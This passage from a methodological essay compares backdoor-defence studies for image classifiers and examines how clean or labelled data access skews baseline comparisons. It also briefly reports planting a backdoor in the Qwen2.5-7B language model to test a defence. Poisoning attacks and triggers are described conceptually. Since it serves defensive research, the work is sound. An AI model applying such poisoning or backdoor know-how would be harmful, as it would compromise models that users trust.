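5. The permitted size of the perturbation grows steadily from zero to 4/255 of the pixel range, because strong perturbations early on would disrupt training.
6. After 50 passes through the images, the student replaces the source model as the starting point for adaptation.

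The main tests use two adaptation methods, SHOT and NRC. SHOT trains the model on its own pseudo-labels and rewards predictions that are confident on each image and varied across images. NRC encourages the model to give similar images the same label.

ANP cannot run on unlabelled data, so the team gave it half of the clean source dataset. They state when describing their experiments that their framework does not allow this, but the results tables list ANP like any other baseline. On OfficeHome, whose four domains have about 2,400 to 4,400 images each, ANP received roughly 1,200 to 2,200 labelled images, whereas Wu and Wang used 500 in their main tests of ANP on CIFAR-10.

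Those numbers understate the privilege in this threat model, because the provider holds the source data and is also the suspected attacker. In the experiments, it had poisoned 10% of that data. A user who wanted ANP's clean sample would have to ask the attacker for it. The user could realistically pay someone to label target images instead, but that would produce a different dataset and require a different experiment.

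The table gives accuracy on attacked OfficeHome images after SHOT adaptation. Sheng and colleagues prefer this score to ASR because adaptation often moves an attacked image from the attacker's class to another wrong class, which lowers ASR without correcting the answer. The Blended attack mixes a fixed picture into the whole image, and SIG adds a pattern of stripes. The last row is recalculated from the published figures.

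| Source domain | ANP, Blended | AdaptGuard, Blended | ANP, SIG | AdaptGuard, SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 37.9% | 53.4% | 50.9% | 62.3% |
| Clipart | 38.2% | 54.0% | 47.0% | 65.8% |
| Product | 29.8% | 47.8% | 45.7% | 59.6% |
| Real World | 1.1% | 51.8% | 1.3% | 61.7% |
| Published average | 26.7% | 51.7% | 36.2% | 62.4% |
| Average without Real World | 35.3% | 51.7% | 47.9% | 62.6% |

ANP scored about 1% because pruning ruined the model, so these scores are not evidence that the backdoor survived. Accuracy on clean images also fell to about 2% in those runs, close to the 1.5% expected from random guessing among 65 classes. On a Real World model without a backdoor, ANP kept 71.6% clean accuracy, so the failure is specific to the two backdoored models.

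Without the failed runs, AdaptGuard still leads ANP in every domain, but its average lead falls from 25.0 to 16.4 points under Blended and from 26.2 to 14.7 under SIG. The two methods then have almost the same clean accuracy under Blended, 67.3% for ANP and 68.0% for AdaptGuard. ANP is also a weak baseline in that test. Its published average is below the 30.6% that SHOT reaches with no added defence, and without the failed runs it is only 3 points above SHOT.

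AdaptGuard's win over a privileged baseline is weaker evidence than usual that it would also lead at equal access, because AdaptGuard had an extra resource too. Its student starts from an ImageNet network that the attacker never touched, while ANP has to repair the provider's weights. Sheng and colleagues describe AdaptGuard as needing no additional resources, and anyone can download such a network, but the network is still a trusted model trained on more than a million labelled photographs.

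Most of the gain against backdoors seems to come from distilling into a new, clean network. On one OfficeHome task under Blended, SHOT alone scored 43.4%, distillation without adversarial examples scored 56.7%, and the full method scored 58.3%. On a task from Office, a smaller dataset, the same three scores were 4.1%, 56.7% and 61.6%. The adversarial examples helped greatly against universal perturbations, where distillation alone was slightly worse than SHOT on both tasks.

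The same tables include a comparison more useful to the user with the photographs, in which Sheng and colleagues added an adversarial-training loss to SHOT, which requires no source data. On OfficeHome this baseline scored 49.7% under Blended and 62.1% under SIG, and AdaptGuard leads it by 2.0 and 0.3 points. With NRC, the leads are 9.8 and 11.4 points. On Office with SHOT, they are 24.4 points and zero. AdaptGuard usually does at least as well as this baseline against backdoors, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the dataset, the attack and the adaptation method, and its 25-point lead over ANP is a poor guide to that size.

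### Marking which methods had labels

Pang and colleagues also gave their baselines labelled images, although their defender has a suspect model and some clean unlabelled images. The headings of their results tables do separate labelled from unlabelled methods.

The defender copies the suspect model and replaces some of the copy's weights with random numbers. The share replaced is 1% in the first layer, rises from 1% to 27% through the next eight blocks, and is 10% in the last layer. Randomising the early layers destroyed what the network had learned about ordinary images, while randomising the later ones weakened the link between trigger and target class with less damage. The defender then trains the copy to match the suspect model's output probabilities on the clean images, which restores the copy's normal behaviour.

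For each of six attacks on CIFAR-10, the team trained 14 backdoored models with different target classes or random seeds. Every baseline received 2,500 labelled images, and the new method received 2,500 without labels. Of the baselines not yet described, Mode Connectivity Repair (MCR) looks for a safer model along a path between two sets of weights, and I-BAU trains the model to resist the most damaging perturbation that I-BAU can find. The last column is calculated from the published results for each attack.

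| Method | Labels | Clean accuracy | ASR, all six attacks | ASR, label-consistent attack | ASR, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 92.7% | 97.2% | 99.6% | 96.7% |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 92.0% | 21.3% | 97.1% | 6.2% |
| Fine-Pruning | Yes | 92.3% | 22.6% | 60.2% | 15.0% |
| MCR | Yes | 87.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| ANP | Yes | 90.1% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| NAD | Yes | 91.8% | 11.3% | 52.7% | 3.0% |
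| I-BAU | Yes | 91.2% | 10.5% | 21.4% | 8.3% |
| Pang and colleagues | No | 91.6% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 4.1% |

In the label-consistent attack, the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. The attacker also distorts those images so that the trigger is easier for the model to learn than the object. The new method's lead over NAD in average ASR comes entirely from this attack. On the other five, NAD has the lower ASR and slightly higher clean accuracy, 91.5% against 91.3%. The attack still belongs in the table, since a real attacker could use it and the unlabelled method stops it. But the average makes the new method look better than NAD in general, when it is much better on one attack and slightly worse on the rest.

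Pang and colleagues conclude that their method, which uses no labels, is on a par with methods that use them. The table compares them directly, so the claim does not depend on guessing how the baselines would perform without labels. On CIFAR-10, the claim holds when ASR and accuracy are considered together, because ANP and MCR have lower ASR but lose more accuracy. The supplementary results are more mixed. When the attacker poisoned 20% of the training set with the BadNets trigger, the new method left an ASR of 19.3%, compared with 1.6% for NAD and 2.0% for I-BAU. On ten classes from ImageNet, fine-tuning and NAD both did slightly better than the new method on ASR and slightly worse on accuracy. ANP, which had the lowest ASR on CIFAR-10, barely reduced ASR on ImageNet.

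The ranking under equal data access is less certain. I-BAU scored worse than the new method on both ASR and accuracy despite having labels, so it would presumably also do worse without them. However, the team ran I-BAU for 100 rounds instead of its usual 5 to match the other methods, and the longer training may have harmed a method designed for short runs. ANP and MCR have lower ASR than the new method, but the table doesn't show whether that would still be true without labels.

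On GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 97.9% to 99.8% because the labelled images served as extra training data, an effect unrelated to backdoors. The unlabelled method finished at 97.1%. It learns by copying the suspect model, so it has little opportunity to correct that model's ordinary mistakes. But its average attack success rate was 0.5%, compared with 54.9% for fine-tuning.

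The new method may also have depended on labels in a way the table headings do not show. The paper describes the share of random weights in each layer as a tuned setting but does not say what data the team used to tune it. Putting more random weights in the early layers than the late ones reduced clean accuracy from 91.6% to 86.3%. A defender without labels could not measure this drop directly, although comparing the copy's predictions with the suspect model's would give some warning. The paper reports only one set of shares, so the team probably did not tune them separately for each attack.

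A curated dataset also remains informative without its labels. Pang and colleagues used half of CIFAR-10's official test set as defence images and the other half for evaluation. Every defence image therefore showed one of the ten right classes, came from the right distribution and had no trigger. The suspect models also labelled such images well. When they trained the student on each image's most likely class instead of the full probabilities, the average attack success rate was 2.8% and accuracy was 90.5%. They explain that most of these pseudo-labels match the true labels.

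Other images worked less well. With 2,500 unlabelled pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, which has different classes, accuracy stayed at 91.1%, but average ASR rose from 3.7% to 15.3% and reached 61.8% under the Blended attack. With road signs, accuracy fell to 82.6% and average ASR rose to 18.0%. The street photographs probably fall between these cases, since they show the right kinds of object in unfamiliar surroundings. For that user, the source of the images may matter as much as the missing labels.

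### Dropping or reducing the baselines

*Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence called DiffAdapt. As in AdaptGuard, which shares some of the same authors, the user has a source model and unlabelled target images, but here the attacker supplies the images. The attacker puts a trigger on pictures of one class, and adaptation teaches the model to associate the trigger with that class, even without labels.

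DiffAdapt adapts the model twice. After the first round, which may have planted a backdoor, it adds random noise to every image and measures how much the model's prediction changes. Predictions for poisoned images should change less, because both the object and the trigger point to the same class. DiffAdapt averages these changes over all images with the same pseudo-label and uses the average as that class's weight in the second round, so a class full of poisoned images has less influence on the final model.

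The team kept only two baselines, CLP and Fine-Pruning, because they can run without labelled clean samples. NAD and ANP do not appear. The table gives ASR for two triggers, a blended cartoon and a computed perturbation. Each cell lists the figure for SHOT first and the figure for NRC second.

| Dataset and trigger | No defence | CLP | Fine-Pruning | DiffAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, Blended | 47.8 / 77.7% | 33.6 / 57.0% | 45.5 / 75.4% | 30.1 / 31.7% |
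| Office, perturbation | 81.6 / 57.6% | 42.0 / 15.1% | 62.7 / 41.3% | 15.4 / 6.0% |
| OfficeHome, Blended | 80.8 / 86.9% | 76.1 / 81.5% | 63.3 / 67.4% | 69.6 / 66.6% |
| OfficeHome, perturbation | 75.8 / 48.6% | 52.0 / 26.2% | 38.2 / 16.4% | 2.6 / 1.7% |
| miniDomainNet, Blended | 45.2 / 50.3% | 48.0 / 55.2% | 28.9 / 33.0% | 19.3 / 32.0% |
| miniDomainNet, perturbation | 77.5 / 51.4% | 59.5 / 41.0% | 27.4 / 9.1% | 20.2 / 14.5% |

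DiffAdapt has a lower attack success rate than CLP in all 12 comparisons. This is the most reliable result in the paper because CLP uses no data, so it neither benefited from disallowed data nor was weakened by its absence. However, CLP kept higher clean accuracy in six of the 12 cases, which contradicts the paper's statement that DiffAdapt is always better on both scores.

DiffAdapt beats Fine-Pruning in ten comparisons and loses in two. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that Fine-Pruning did better on OfficeHome with the Blended trigger, where neither defence worked well. They do not discuss the other loss, on miniDomainNet with the perturbation trigger and NRC, where Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 9.1% and DiffAdapt 14.5%. Two of the ten wins are by a point or less.

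This version of Fine-Pruning also appears to be incomplete. The DiffAdapt paper describes the pruning but not the fine-tuning on labelled images that should follow it. The accuracy figures are consistent with that omission, since Fine-Pruning lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 7 points in these tests. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Pang and colleagues, which included fine-tuning, it lowered clean accuracy by half a point and kept the highest accuracy of any defence. The DiffAdapt description also reverses the pruning rule. Liu and colleagues remove the neurons that respond least to clean images, but the DiffAdapt paper describes removing neurons with high average activation. If the experiments followed that description, the row labelled Fine-Pruning contains results for a different method from the one Liu and colleagues published.

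Removing the fine-tuning step does not eliminate the need for disallowed data. The pruning step still needs clean images, even if it needs no labels, and in this threat model the user cannot tell which images are clean.

Dropping NAD and ANP avoids a misleading row but also removes a useful reference point. A row for ANP, clearly marked as using clean labelled data, would have shown whether an ASR of 70% on OfficeHome reflects a very difficult attack or a weakness in label-free defences.

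*SSDA Secure Source Free Domain Adaptation* (2023) argues generally for dropping such baselines, on the grounds that existing defences become practically ineffective without source data or target labels. Its own defence compresses the source model once, then penalises each layer's spectral norm (the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input) during adaptation to suppress channels that react strongly to a trigger. CLP prunes channels on much the same principle and needs no data, so this argument does not rule it out as a baseline. In the DiffAdapt tests, CLP was nearly useless against some attacks but cut ASR from 57.6% to 15.1% against another. However, those attacks came through the target data, whereas SSDA addresses a backdoor already in the source model.

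### Substituting for the missing labels

Researchers can keep a baseline that needs labels by giving it pseudo-labels. Experiments by Pang and colleagues suggest that backdoored models can produce good ones, at least on familiar images. *REFINE* (2025) adds some evidence from a different distribution. This defence trains a module to transform each image before it reaches the suspect model, using that model's own predictions as pseudo-labels. In one test, the team trained the module on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but a different mix of images. ASR under the BadNets attack fell below 1.5%, and accuracy dropped by less than 3 points. This result covers only one attack, but the same pseudo-labels could also let NAD or ANP run without true labels.

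The choice of substitute can greatly change the result. Lo and Patel (2022) found this for adversarial training in *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. Their defender has labelled source images and unlabelled target images. They compared several ways of doing adversarial training without target labels on VisDA, measuring accuracy under a simple one-step attack.

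| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 73.2% | 21.2% |
| Adversarial training on source images | 62.9% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial training on pseudo-labelled target images | 33.1% | 27.1% |
| Matching raw outputs on target images, L1 distance | 56.2% | 15.8% |
| Matching raw outputs on target images, L2 distance | 51.3% | 26.0% |
| Matching predictions on target images, KL divergence | 67.1% | 35.0% |

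The last three rows use no labels on the target images. The model is trained to give similar outputs for an image and its perturbed copy, and the rows differ only in the similarity measure. With one measure the model became less robust than with no adversarial training, and with another it gained 14 points. A researcher who needed a label-free adversarial training baseline could have picked any of these rows. The final method, ARTUDA, adds clean target images to the KL version and processes all the images together. It reached 41.4% under attack.

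The pseudo-label result is suspiciously low. The pseudo-labels came from a model with 73.2% clean accuracy, yet the model trained on them reached only 33.1%. Lo and Patel blame errors in the pseudo-labels. About 27% were wrong, but Uesato and colleagues found that robust accuracy barely changed as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose to 23%. On the same benchmark, Wang and colleagues' pseudo-label baseline kept 69.6% accuracy under a much stronger type of attack. Their training and tuning differed from Lo and Patel's, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests a fault in Lo and Patel's implementation. ARTUDA's reported lead over pseudo-labelling is therefore probably too large.

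In the main comparison, Lo and Patel ran standard adversarial training and TRADES on the labelled source images. Under a stronger, multi-step attack on VisDA, standard adversarial training kept 21.3% accuracy, TRADES 29.7% and ARTUDA 44.3%. On an OfficeHome task, TRADES was slightly ahead of ARTUDA, at 41.6% against 41.3%. All three methods had access to the same data, but only ARTUDA trained on perturbed target images. TRADES, which partly inspired ARTUDA's loss, contains a term that compares predictions on clean and perturbed images without using a label. A stronger baseline would have applied that term to the target images too.

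### Pre-trained models that carry label information

Another way to avoid target labels is to start from a model that is already robust. *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called RFA, which trains the model's internal features during adaptation to resemble those of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The feature-matching step uses no labels, but the four networks were trained on the full set of ImageNet labels.

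Awais and colleagues measured the value of this resource with a baseline called robust pre-training, which runs an existing adaptation method unchanged but starts from an adversarially trained network. On VisDA with an adaptation method called MDD, this baseline raised accuracy under attack from 4.0% to 39.5%, while RFA reached 47.7%. About 35 of RFA's 44 points of improvement could therefore come from changing the starting network. In a separate test, RFA with feature matching reached only 7.6% accuracy under attack when it started from an ordinary network, compared with 40.6% from a robust one.

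RFA and robust pre-training have nearly equal access, because both use robust ImageNet networks, though RFA has more of them. On VisDA, RFA was more accurate under attack than robust pre-training with four of the six adaptation methods tested. With DANN, one of the most widely used methods, RFA was less accurate, at 34.1% compared with 38.2%. Without the robust pre-training baseline, readers would see RFA improve robustness with all six methods and might credit feature matching for the entire improvement.

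Lo and Patel point out that RFA depends on these outside networks and that training them takes a lot of computation. ARTUDA does not need them, yet it kept more accuracy under attack than RFA in all three comparisons, by 6.6 points with DANN, 1.6 with JAN and 0.1 with CDAN. Because RFA had the extra resource, these results favour ARTUDA on robustness. With JAN and CDAN, however, RFA's clean accuracy was at least 4 points higher, so neither method is better on both scores there.

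The smallest lead, 0.1 points with CDAN, is also too small to interpret. Lo and Patel's figures for RFA match those in the original paper, so the two methods apparently never ran in the same experiment, and the undefended models in the two papers differ by as much as 2 points in clean accuracy. Copying published scores guarantees that a baseline runs as its designers intended, but the comparison then reflects every other difference between the two laboratories.

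For the user with the street photographs, a paper can reasonably allow a robust or trusted ImageNet network, because anyone can download one. Such a network is responsible for much of the result in both RFA and AdaptGuard, so the access setting should list it along with the images and labels, and baselines that could use it should receive it too.

### Re-running the baseline with worse data

In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021), Roh, Whang and colleagues measured how much a privileged baseline depended on its extra data. An attacker poisons tabular training data by flipping 10% of the labels, and the defender wants a classifier that is accurate and treats two groups alike. The new method uses no clean data. It repeatedly selects the training records with the lowest error while keeping the groups balanced.

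The new method's main competitor, FR-Train, trains a classifier against two other networks. One tries to detect unequal treatment of the groups, and the other uses a clean validation set to detect the influence of corrupted data. The new method's defender has no such set. Roh and colleagues ran FR-Train with the clean set, with a validation set that had 10% of its labels flipped, and with that noisy set after filtering it with ITLM, an existing technique that discards high-error records.

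The table shows the results on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The unfairness score (lower is better) is the largest gap between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate, among people with the same true outcome.

| Method | Validation set | Accuracy | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FR-Train | Clean | 62.0% | 0.074 |
| FR-Train | Noisy, then filtered | 53.1% | 0.087 |
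| FR-Train | Noisy | 50.2% | 0.073 |
| Roh and colleagues | None | 52.1% | 0.044 |

With these runs, every term of the gap identity has a value. The new method trails the privileged version of FR-Train by 9.9 points of accuracy. It trails the filtered version by 1.0 point, and the clean labels were worth 8.9 points to FR-Train, so

$$-9.9 = -1.0 - 8.9.$$

If the noisy version is used as the equal-access baseline, the new method leads by 1.9 points and the clean labels added 11.8. Which method leads again depends on the choice of substitute, but the lead is small either way. Accuracy varied by about 3 points between repeated runs of FR-Train, so the two methods are level at equal access. Almost all of the published gap came from the clean validation set. The new method is fairer in all three comparisons.

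Without clean data, both methods are only 50% to 53% accurate on a yes-or-no question, which is close to random guessing. A reader choosing between them might reasonably spend money on checking labels instead, and only the privileged row shows that this would help.

Roh and colleagues write that FR-Train's performance can serve as an upper bound for their own method, because FR-Train has additional data. This bound does not strictly hold in their tests on synthetic data, where their method was slightly more accurate than FR-Train with its clean set (72.7% against 72.2%) and slightly fairer. A method's performance with extra data limits only what the same method can do without it, provided the data does no harm. A different method may do better because it is better designed.

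In the equal-access rows, Roh and colleagues still assume that the true share of correct labels is known. Both the new method and the ITLM filter need this number to decide how many records to keep. A real defender would have to estimate it. The paper suggests using cross-validation, but its results do not show how much accuracy either method would lose if the estimate were wrong.

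## Experiments that vary the amount and purity of the defender's clean data

Roh and colleagues re-ran FR-Train with a noisy validation set. Because they changed only the baseline's data, they could measure how much its clean labels helped. Other teams have run similar experiments on backdoor defences. Some vary the number of clean images, others add poisoned images to the clean set, and one replaces the clean set with a sample selected from poisoned data with the help of a pre-trained model.

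### Comparing a backdoored model with a clean twin

Papers usually report the side effect of a defence as the clean accuracy that a backdoored model loses under it. This figure includes the effect the defence would have on any model, backdoored or not. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, measured that part separately. For each backdoored model, they trained a twin with the same recipe, learning-rate schedule and random seed but without the poison. They then ran the same defence on both, with the same amount of clean data, and called the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container.

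The twins in their main tests were trained on slightly poisoned data because the BackdoorBench software does not allow a poisoning rate of zero. Each twin's training set of 50,000 images contained up to ten poisoned ones, and the team accepted a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. When they bypassed the restriction and trained twins with no poison, the tare changed by at most 0.35 points.

The table shows results, averaged over eleven seeds, for a BadNets attack that poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, SAU uses adversarial perturbations to make the model unlearn the backdoor, and ABL looks for poisoned training examples and makes the model unlearn them.

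| Defence | Accuracy lost by backdoored model (points) | Accuracy lost by twin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL | 9.39 | 33.20 |

ABL ruined its twins' accuracy because it found no poisoned examples and unlearned clean ones instead. Averaged over the other seven defences, the backdoored models lost 2.34 points of accuracy and the twins lost 1.98. The 0.36-point difference can't be attributed to removing the backdoor, because the two groups started at different accuracies. Poisoning had already lowered the accuracy of the backdoored models, so the twins started 2.06 points higher and had more accuracy to lose. Xu and colleagues therefore report the tare (the twins' loss) beside the backdoored models' loss and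 do not subtract it.

The tare is useful to someone who does not know whether a downloaded model has a backdoor, like the user with the street photographs. If the chance of a backdoor is $p$, the expected cost of a defence is

$$(1-p)\times\text{twin's loss} + p\times\text{backdoored model's loss}.$$

On the figures above, Fine-Pruning performs better than fine-tuning if the model is certainly backdoored, but fine-tuning performs better if $p$ is below about 43%. Four pairs of defences changed order in this way on BadNets. However, the team devised this test after seeing the data, and no reversal was statistically reliable on the two other attacks they checked.

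The tare also depends on how thoroughly the attacker trained the model. Training normally ends at a low learning rate, which raises accuracy. For three of its sixteen attacks, BackdoorBench schedules the first learning-rate reduction for epoch 100 of a 100-epoch run, so the reduction never takes effect and the models remain under-trained. A defender who fine-tunes such a model completes its training and so raises its accuracy.

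Xu and colleagues tested this by changing only the schedule. WaNet, one of the three attacks, uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger. Its twins gained an average of 1.84 points of clean accuracy from fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD under the original schedule, which did not reduce the learning rate, but lost 0.78 points under one that did. For BadNets twins, switching to a schedule without the reduction turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08. Labelled images can therefore raise a baseline's clean accuracy for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, as they did when Pang and colleagues fine-tuned road-sign classifiers.

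### How the amount of clean data changes the result

Xu and colleagues then varied the amount of clean data from 1% to 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set. They used ten pairs of models from their own training code, with 5% of the training images poisoned. They tested Fine-Pruning, which removed 30% of the channels in most layers, and plain fine-tuning. Both defences trained for ten passes through the clean sample. In the table, "removed" means that ASR fell to 5% or below. Some rows have nine models because one run did not finish.

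| Clean data | Fine-Pruning: twin's loss (points) | Fine-Pruning: backdoor removed | Fine-tuning: twin's loss (points) | Fine-tuning: backdoor removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (500 images) | 3.79 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% (2,500) | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% (5,000) | 1.72 | 9 of 9 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% (10,000) | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% (50,000) | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

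More clean data greatly reduced the accuracy lost to Fine-Pruning but did not change how often the defence worked. With every amount of clean data, the backdoored models lost almost the same amount of accuracy as matching models without a backdoor, so pruning and retraining caused nearly all of the loss in this set-up.

The range from 0.28 to 3.79 points is about as wide as the range of headline drops in accuracy in five well-known defence papers, which runs from 0.2 to 3.6. Those papers used different amounts of clean data. In their main tests, ANP used 1% of the training set, NAD used 5% and Neural Cleanse used 10%. A two-point difference between the drops reported in two of these papers could come entirely from the amount of clean data.

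Fine-tuning on 1% of the training set, by contrast, reduced accuracy very little but removed no backdoors. It became reliable only with the whole training set, and a defender with that much clean data, 50,000 labelled images, could simply train a new model.

This sweep varies the amount of training along with the amount of data. Ten passes through 500 images process 5,000 images, while ten passes through the full set process 500,000. Xu and colleagues attribute the effect to the number of training steps in one appendix and to the data in another. An experiment that kept the number of steps fixed would show which is right. The distinction matters to a defender because extra steps on the same images require only computing time, while extra labels require someone's work.

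The same pattern appeared in ordinary model compression, with no backdoor involved. Pruning 60% of a network and retraining it lowered accuracy by 27.8 points with 1% of the data, 12.3 with 5% and 1.1 with all of it. With 20% pruned, the loss fell only from 2.8 points to 0.3 as the amount of data increased. Defences that remove more of a network should therefore lose more accuracy when clean data is scarce.

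The result did not carry over to a language model. The team planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B and fine-tuned it and its twin on between 250 and 4,000 clean examples. They scored both on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The twin lost between 7.5 and 14.4 points, with no trend as the number of examples increased. The experiment used only one pair of models, and two of the ten training runs were visibly unstable, so it provides little evidence about how budgets affect language models in general.

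A related test suggests that the choice of examples can matter as much as their number. The team ran a published defence that moves the model's weights partway back towards those of the original pre-trained model and then fine-tunes on clean text, using three random samples of the same size. All three runs removed the backdoor, but the reported performance fell by 8.60 points in one run and rose by 0.45 and 0.70 points in the other two. Unstable training may explain some of this spread. Either way, a paper that reported only one of these runs could have concluded that the defence does no harm to performance or that it does a lot.

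The same amount of clean data can also be enough for one backdoored model but not for another. With 5% clean data and the same fine-tuning settings, BadNets models trained by BackdoorBench had an average ASR of 1.5% after the defence, while models trained with the team's own code had 37%. When the team copied BackdoorBench's training recipe, the ASR after fine-tuning was only 2%. Changing the learning rate alone was not enough, and the team did not identify the cause of the difference. A claim that a defence "needs 5% clean data" therefore applies to a particular way of training the backdoored model.

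### Comparing several defences at three budgets

Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, varied the amount of clean data given to several defences. Their defender trains a model on an untrusted dataset and also has a small clean set. NT-ML first trains a network on the untrusted data in the usual way, so that network learns the backdoor. It then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities for every class except the labelled one. For a dog image with a trigger and the false label "truck", "dog" usually has the highest remaining probability, so the second network learns a weaker link between the trigger and "truck". Finally, the two networks train each other on the clean set.

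Huo and Wolter compared NT-ML with fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD, ANP and FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that corrects unusually large weights. They tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 with clean sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data. They give full results only for 5% and plot the rest, so the figures for 1% and 10% are approximate.

With 1% clean data, some baselines failed. FT-SAM left an ASR of roughly 80% against BadNets, compared with 2.1% when it had 5% clean data. ANP left roughly 80% against Narcissus, an attack that keeps every label correct, and 53.7% when it had 5% clean data. With 10% clean data, most defences reduced ASR below 40% against every attack. NT-ML had the lowest worst-case ASR at all three budgets, but its lead was much larger at 1% than at 5% or 10%.

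These results are some of the clearest evidence that the clean-data budget affects the gap between methods, but the comparison isn't equal. All six methods received the same clean images, but NT-ML also trained a second network on the full poisoned training set, while the five baselines only repair the finished model. Training the second network reduced average ASR on CIFAR-10 by 16 points before NT-ML used any clean images. The extra data may matter most when clean images are scarce, which would explain part of NT-ML's large lead at 1%. NT-ML's two main settings also came from tests scored partly on attack success.

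The 5% results also show how much an average depends on the choice of attacks. Over the six attacks, the average ASR was 3.3% with NT-ML and 16.1% with FT-SAM. Without the label-consistent attack, which FT-SAM failed to stop, the averages were 3.6% for NT-ML and 3.0% for FT-SAM.

### Settings and coding errors that change what the defender knows

Two defenders with the same number of clean images can still have different information. Xu and colleagues found an example in BackdoorBench's version of ANP. The software tries a range of pruning thresholds and discards those that lower clean accuracy by 10% or more of its original value. From the rest, it keeps the one with the lowest attack success on the test set, which a real defender could not measure without the trigger.

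The team had saved the results for every threshold, so without retraining they could apply a different rule, which prunes as much as the accuracy limit allows and does not use attack success rate (ASR). With this rule, the twin's loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points under BadNets and from 1.78 to 6.79 under WaNet. The two rules gave the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs on backdoored models, but in only 35 of 110 on twins. A twin has no backdoor, so small differences in its measured ASR are noise, and the original rule often selected a threshold that pruned very little.

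Part of the 6.44-point loss comes from the new stopping rule, under which ANP always prunes up to a generous limit. In separate tests with a limit of two points, ANP lost 2.0 points and removed the backdoor from only 3 of 14 models. The loss depends heavily on the stopping rule, so a paper has to report that rule along with the number of clean images.

Xu and colleagues also describe mistakes in their own code. In one, the attacker and the defender drew images using the same sequence of random numbers, so the defender's "clean sample" consisted of correctly labelled copies of exactly the images the attacker had poisoned. No real defender could obtain this sample without already knowing which images to distrust.

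Correcting the mistake left the number of clean images unchanged but made the defences less successful. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the number of runs that removed the backdoor fell from 47 of 48 to 37 of 48. For a version of Fine-Pruning that prunes only the last convolutional layer, it fell from 18 of 32 to none. The description "5% clean data" fits both versions of the experiment, so a paper should also state how it drew the clean sample and whether the draw was independent of the poisoning.

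Another mistake made the NAD baseline look worse. NAD relies on a fine-tuned teacher, and the team trained theirs at too low a learning rate to remove the backdoor. NAD then failed on all 14 models. With a higher learning rate for the teacher, it removed the backdoor from 13 of the 14. A reader who saw only the first result might have wrongly concluded that NAD needed more clean data.

### Poisoned images in the clean set

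Most papers that give a defender clean data assume that all of it is clean. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested what happens when a few poisoned examples get in. They call the supposedly clean sample the base set, and chose five defences that rely on one:

- Frequency Detector looks for poisoned images in a training set.
- MNTD decides whether a model has a backdoor.
- Neural Cleanse and I-BAU remove backdoors.
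- MW-Net trains a model on data with many wrong labels.

The score for MNTD is the area under the ROC curve, which is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing.

| Defence | Score | Clean base set | Contaminated base set | Poisoned examples in base set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | Poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 of 100 |
| MNTD | Area under the curve | 99.92% | 62.78% | 10 of 1,000 |
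| Neural Cleanse | ASR | 18.83% | 62.67% | 30 of 1,000 |
| I-BAU | ASR | 12.58% | 81.82% | 8 of 1,000 |
| MW-Net | Clean accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% | 20 of 100 |

A single poisoned image made Frequency Detector useless. A contaminated base set also undid most of the effect of Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, compared with an attack success rate of 97.4% without any defence. MW-Net held up better, and was still about 12 percentage points more accurate than training with no defence when 20% of its base set was mislabelled.

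According to the paper's abstract, these defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% contamination. In this table, only I-BAU was tested below 1%, and the levels for the others were 1%, 3% and 20%. The main conclusion still holds for the first four defences, because 3% contamination is easy to miss, but the table contains no evidence that MW-Net is so fragile.

Zeng and colleagues explain why I-BAU is more sensitive to contamination than Neural Cleanse. Both methods add a reconstructed trigger to some images in the base set and train the model to label them correctly. Contaminated images train it to do the opposite. I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images, so a few contaminated images can outweigh them.

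These results are a reason for caution about baselines that receive data from the suspected attacker. In the AdaptGuard experiments, ANP received clean source data, but about one image in ten would have been poisoned in a random sample from the source provider, more than three times the level that disabled Neural Cleanse. Zeng and colleagues did not test ANP, so how much the poisoned images would have weakened it is unknown.

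Checking images by hand can leave poisoned ones in the data. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, people were good at spotting poisoned images with wrong labels but still missed many. When the attacker altered only the image and left the label correct, people did little better than random selection. Several automatic outlier detectors did worse than random selection on some attacks.

Their own method, META-SIFT, assumes that poisoned examples follow a different distribution from clean ones. A model trained only on the clean part of a dataset should then make large errors on the poisoned part. META-SIFT looks for the division of the dataset that makes these errors as large as possible:

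1. It gives every example an adjustable weight for how likely the example is to belong to the clean part, because trying every possible division would take too long.
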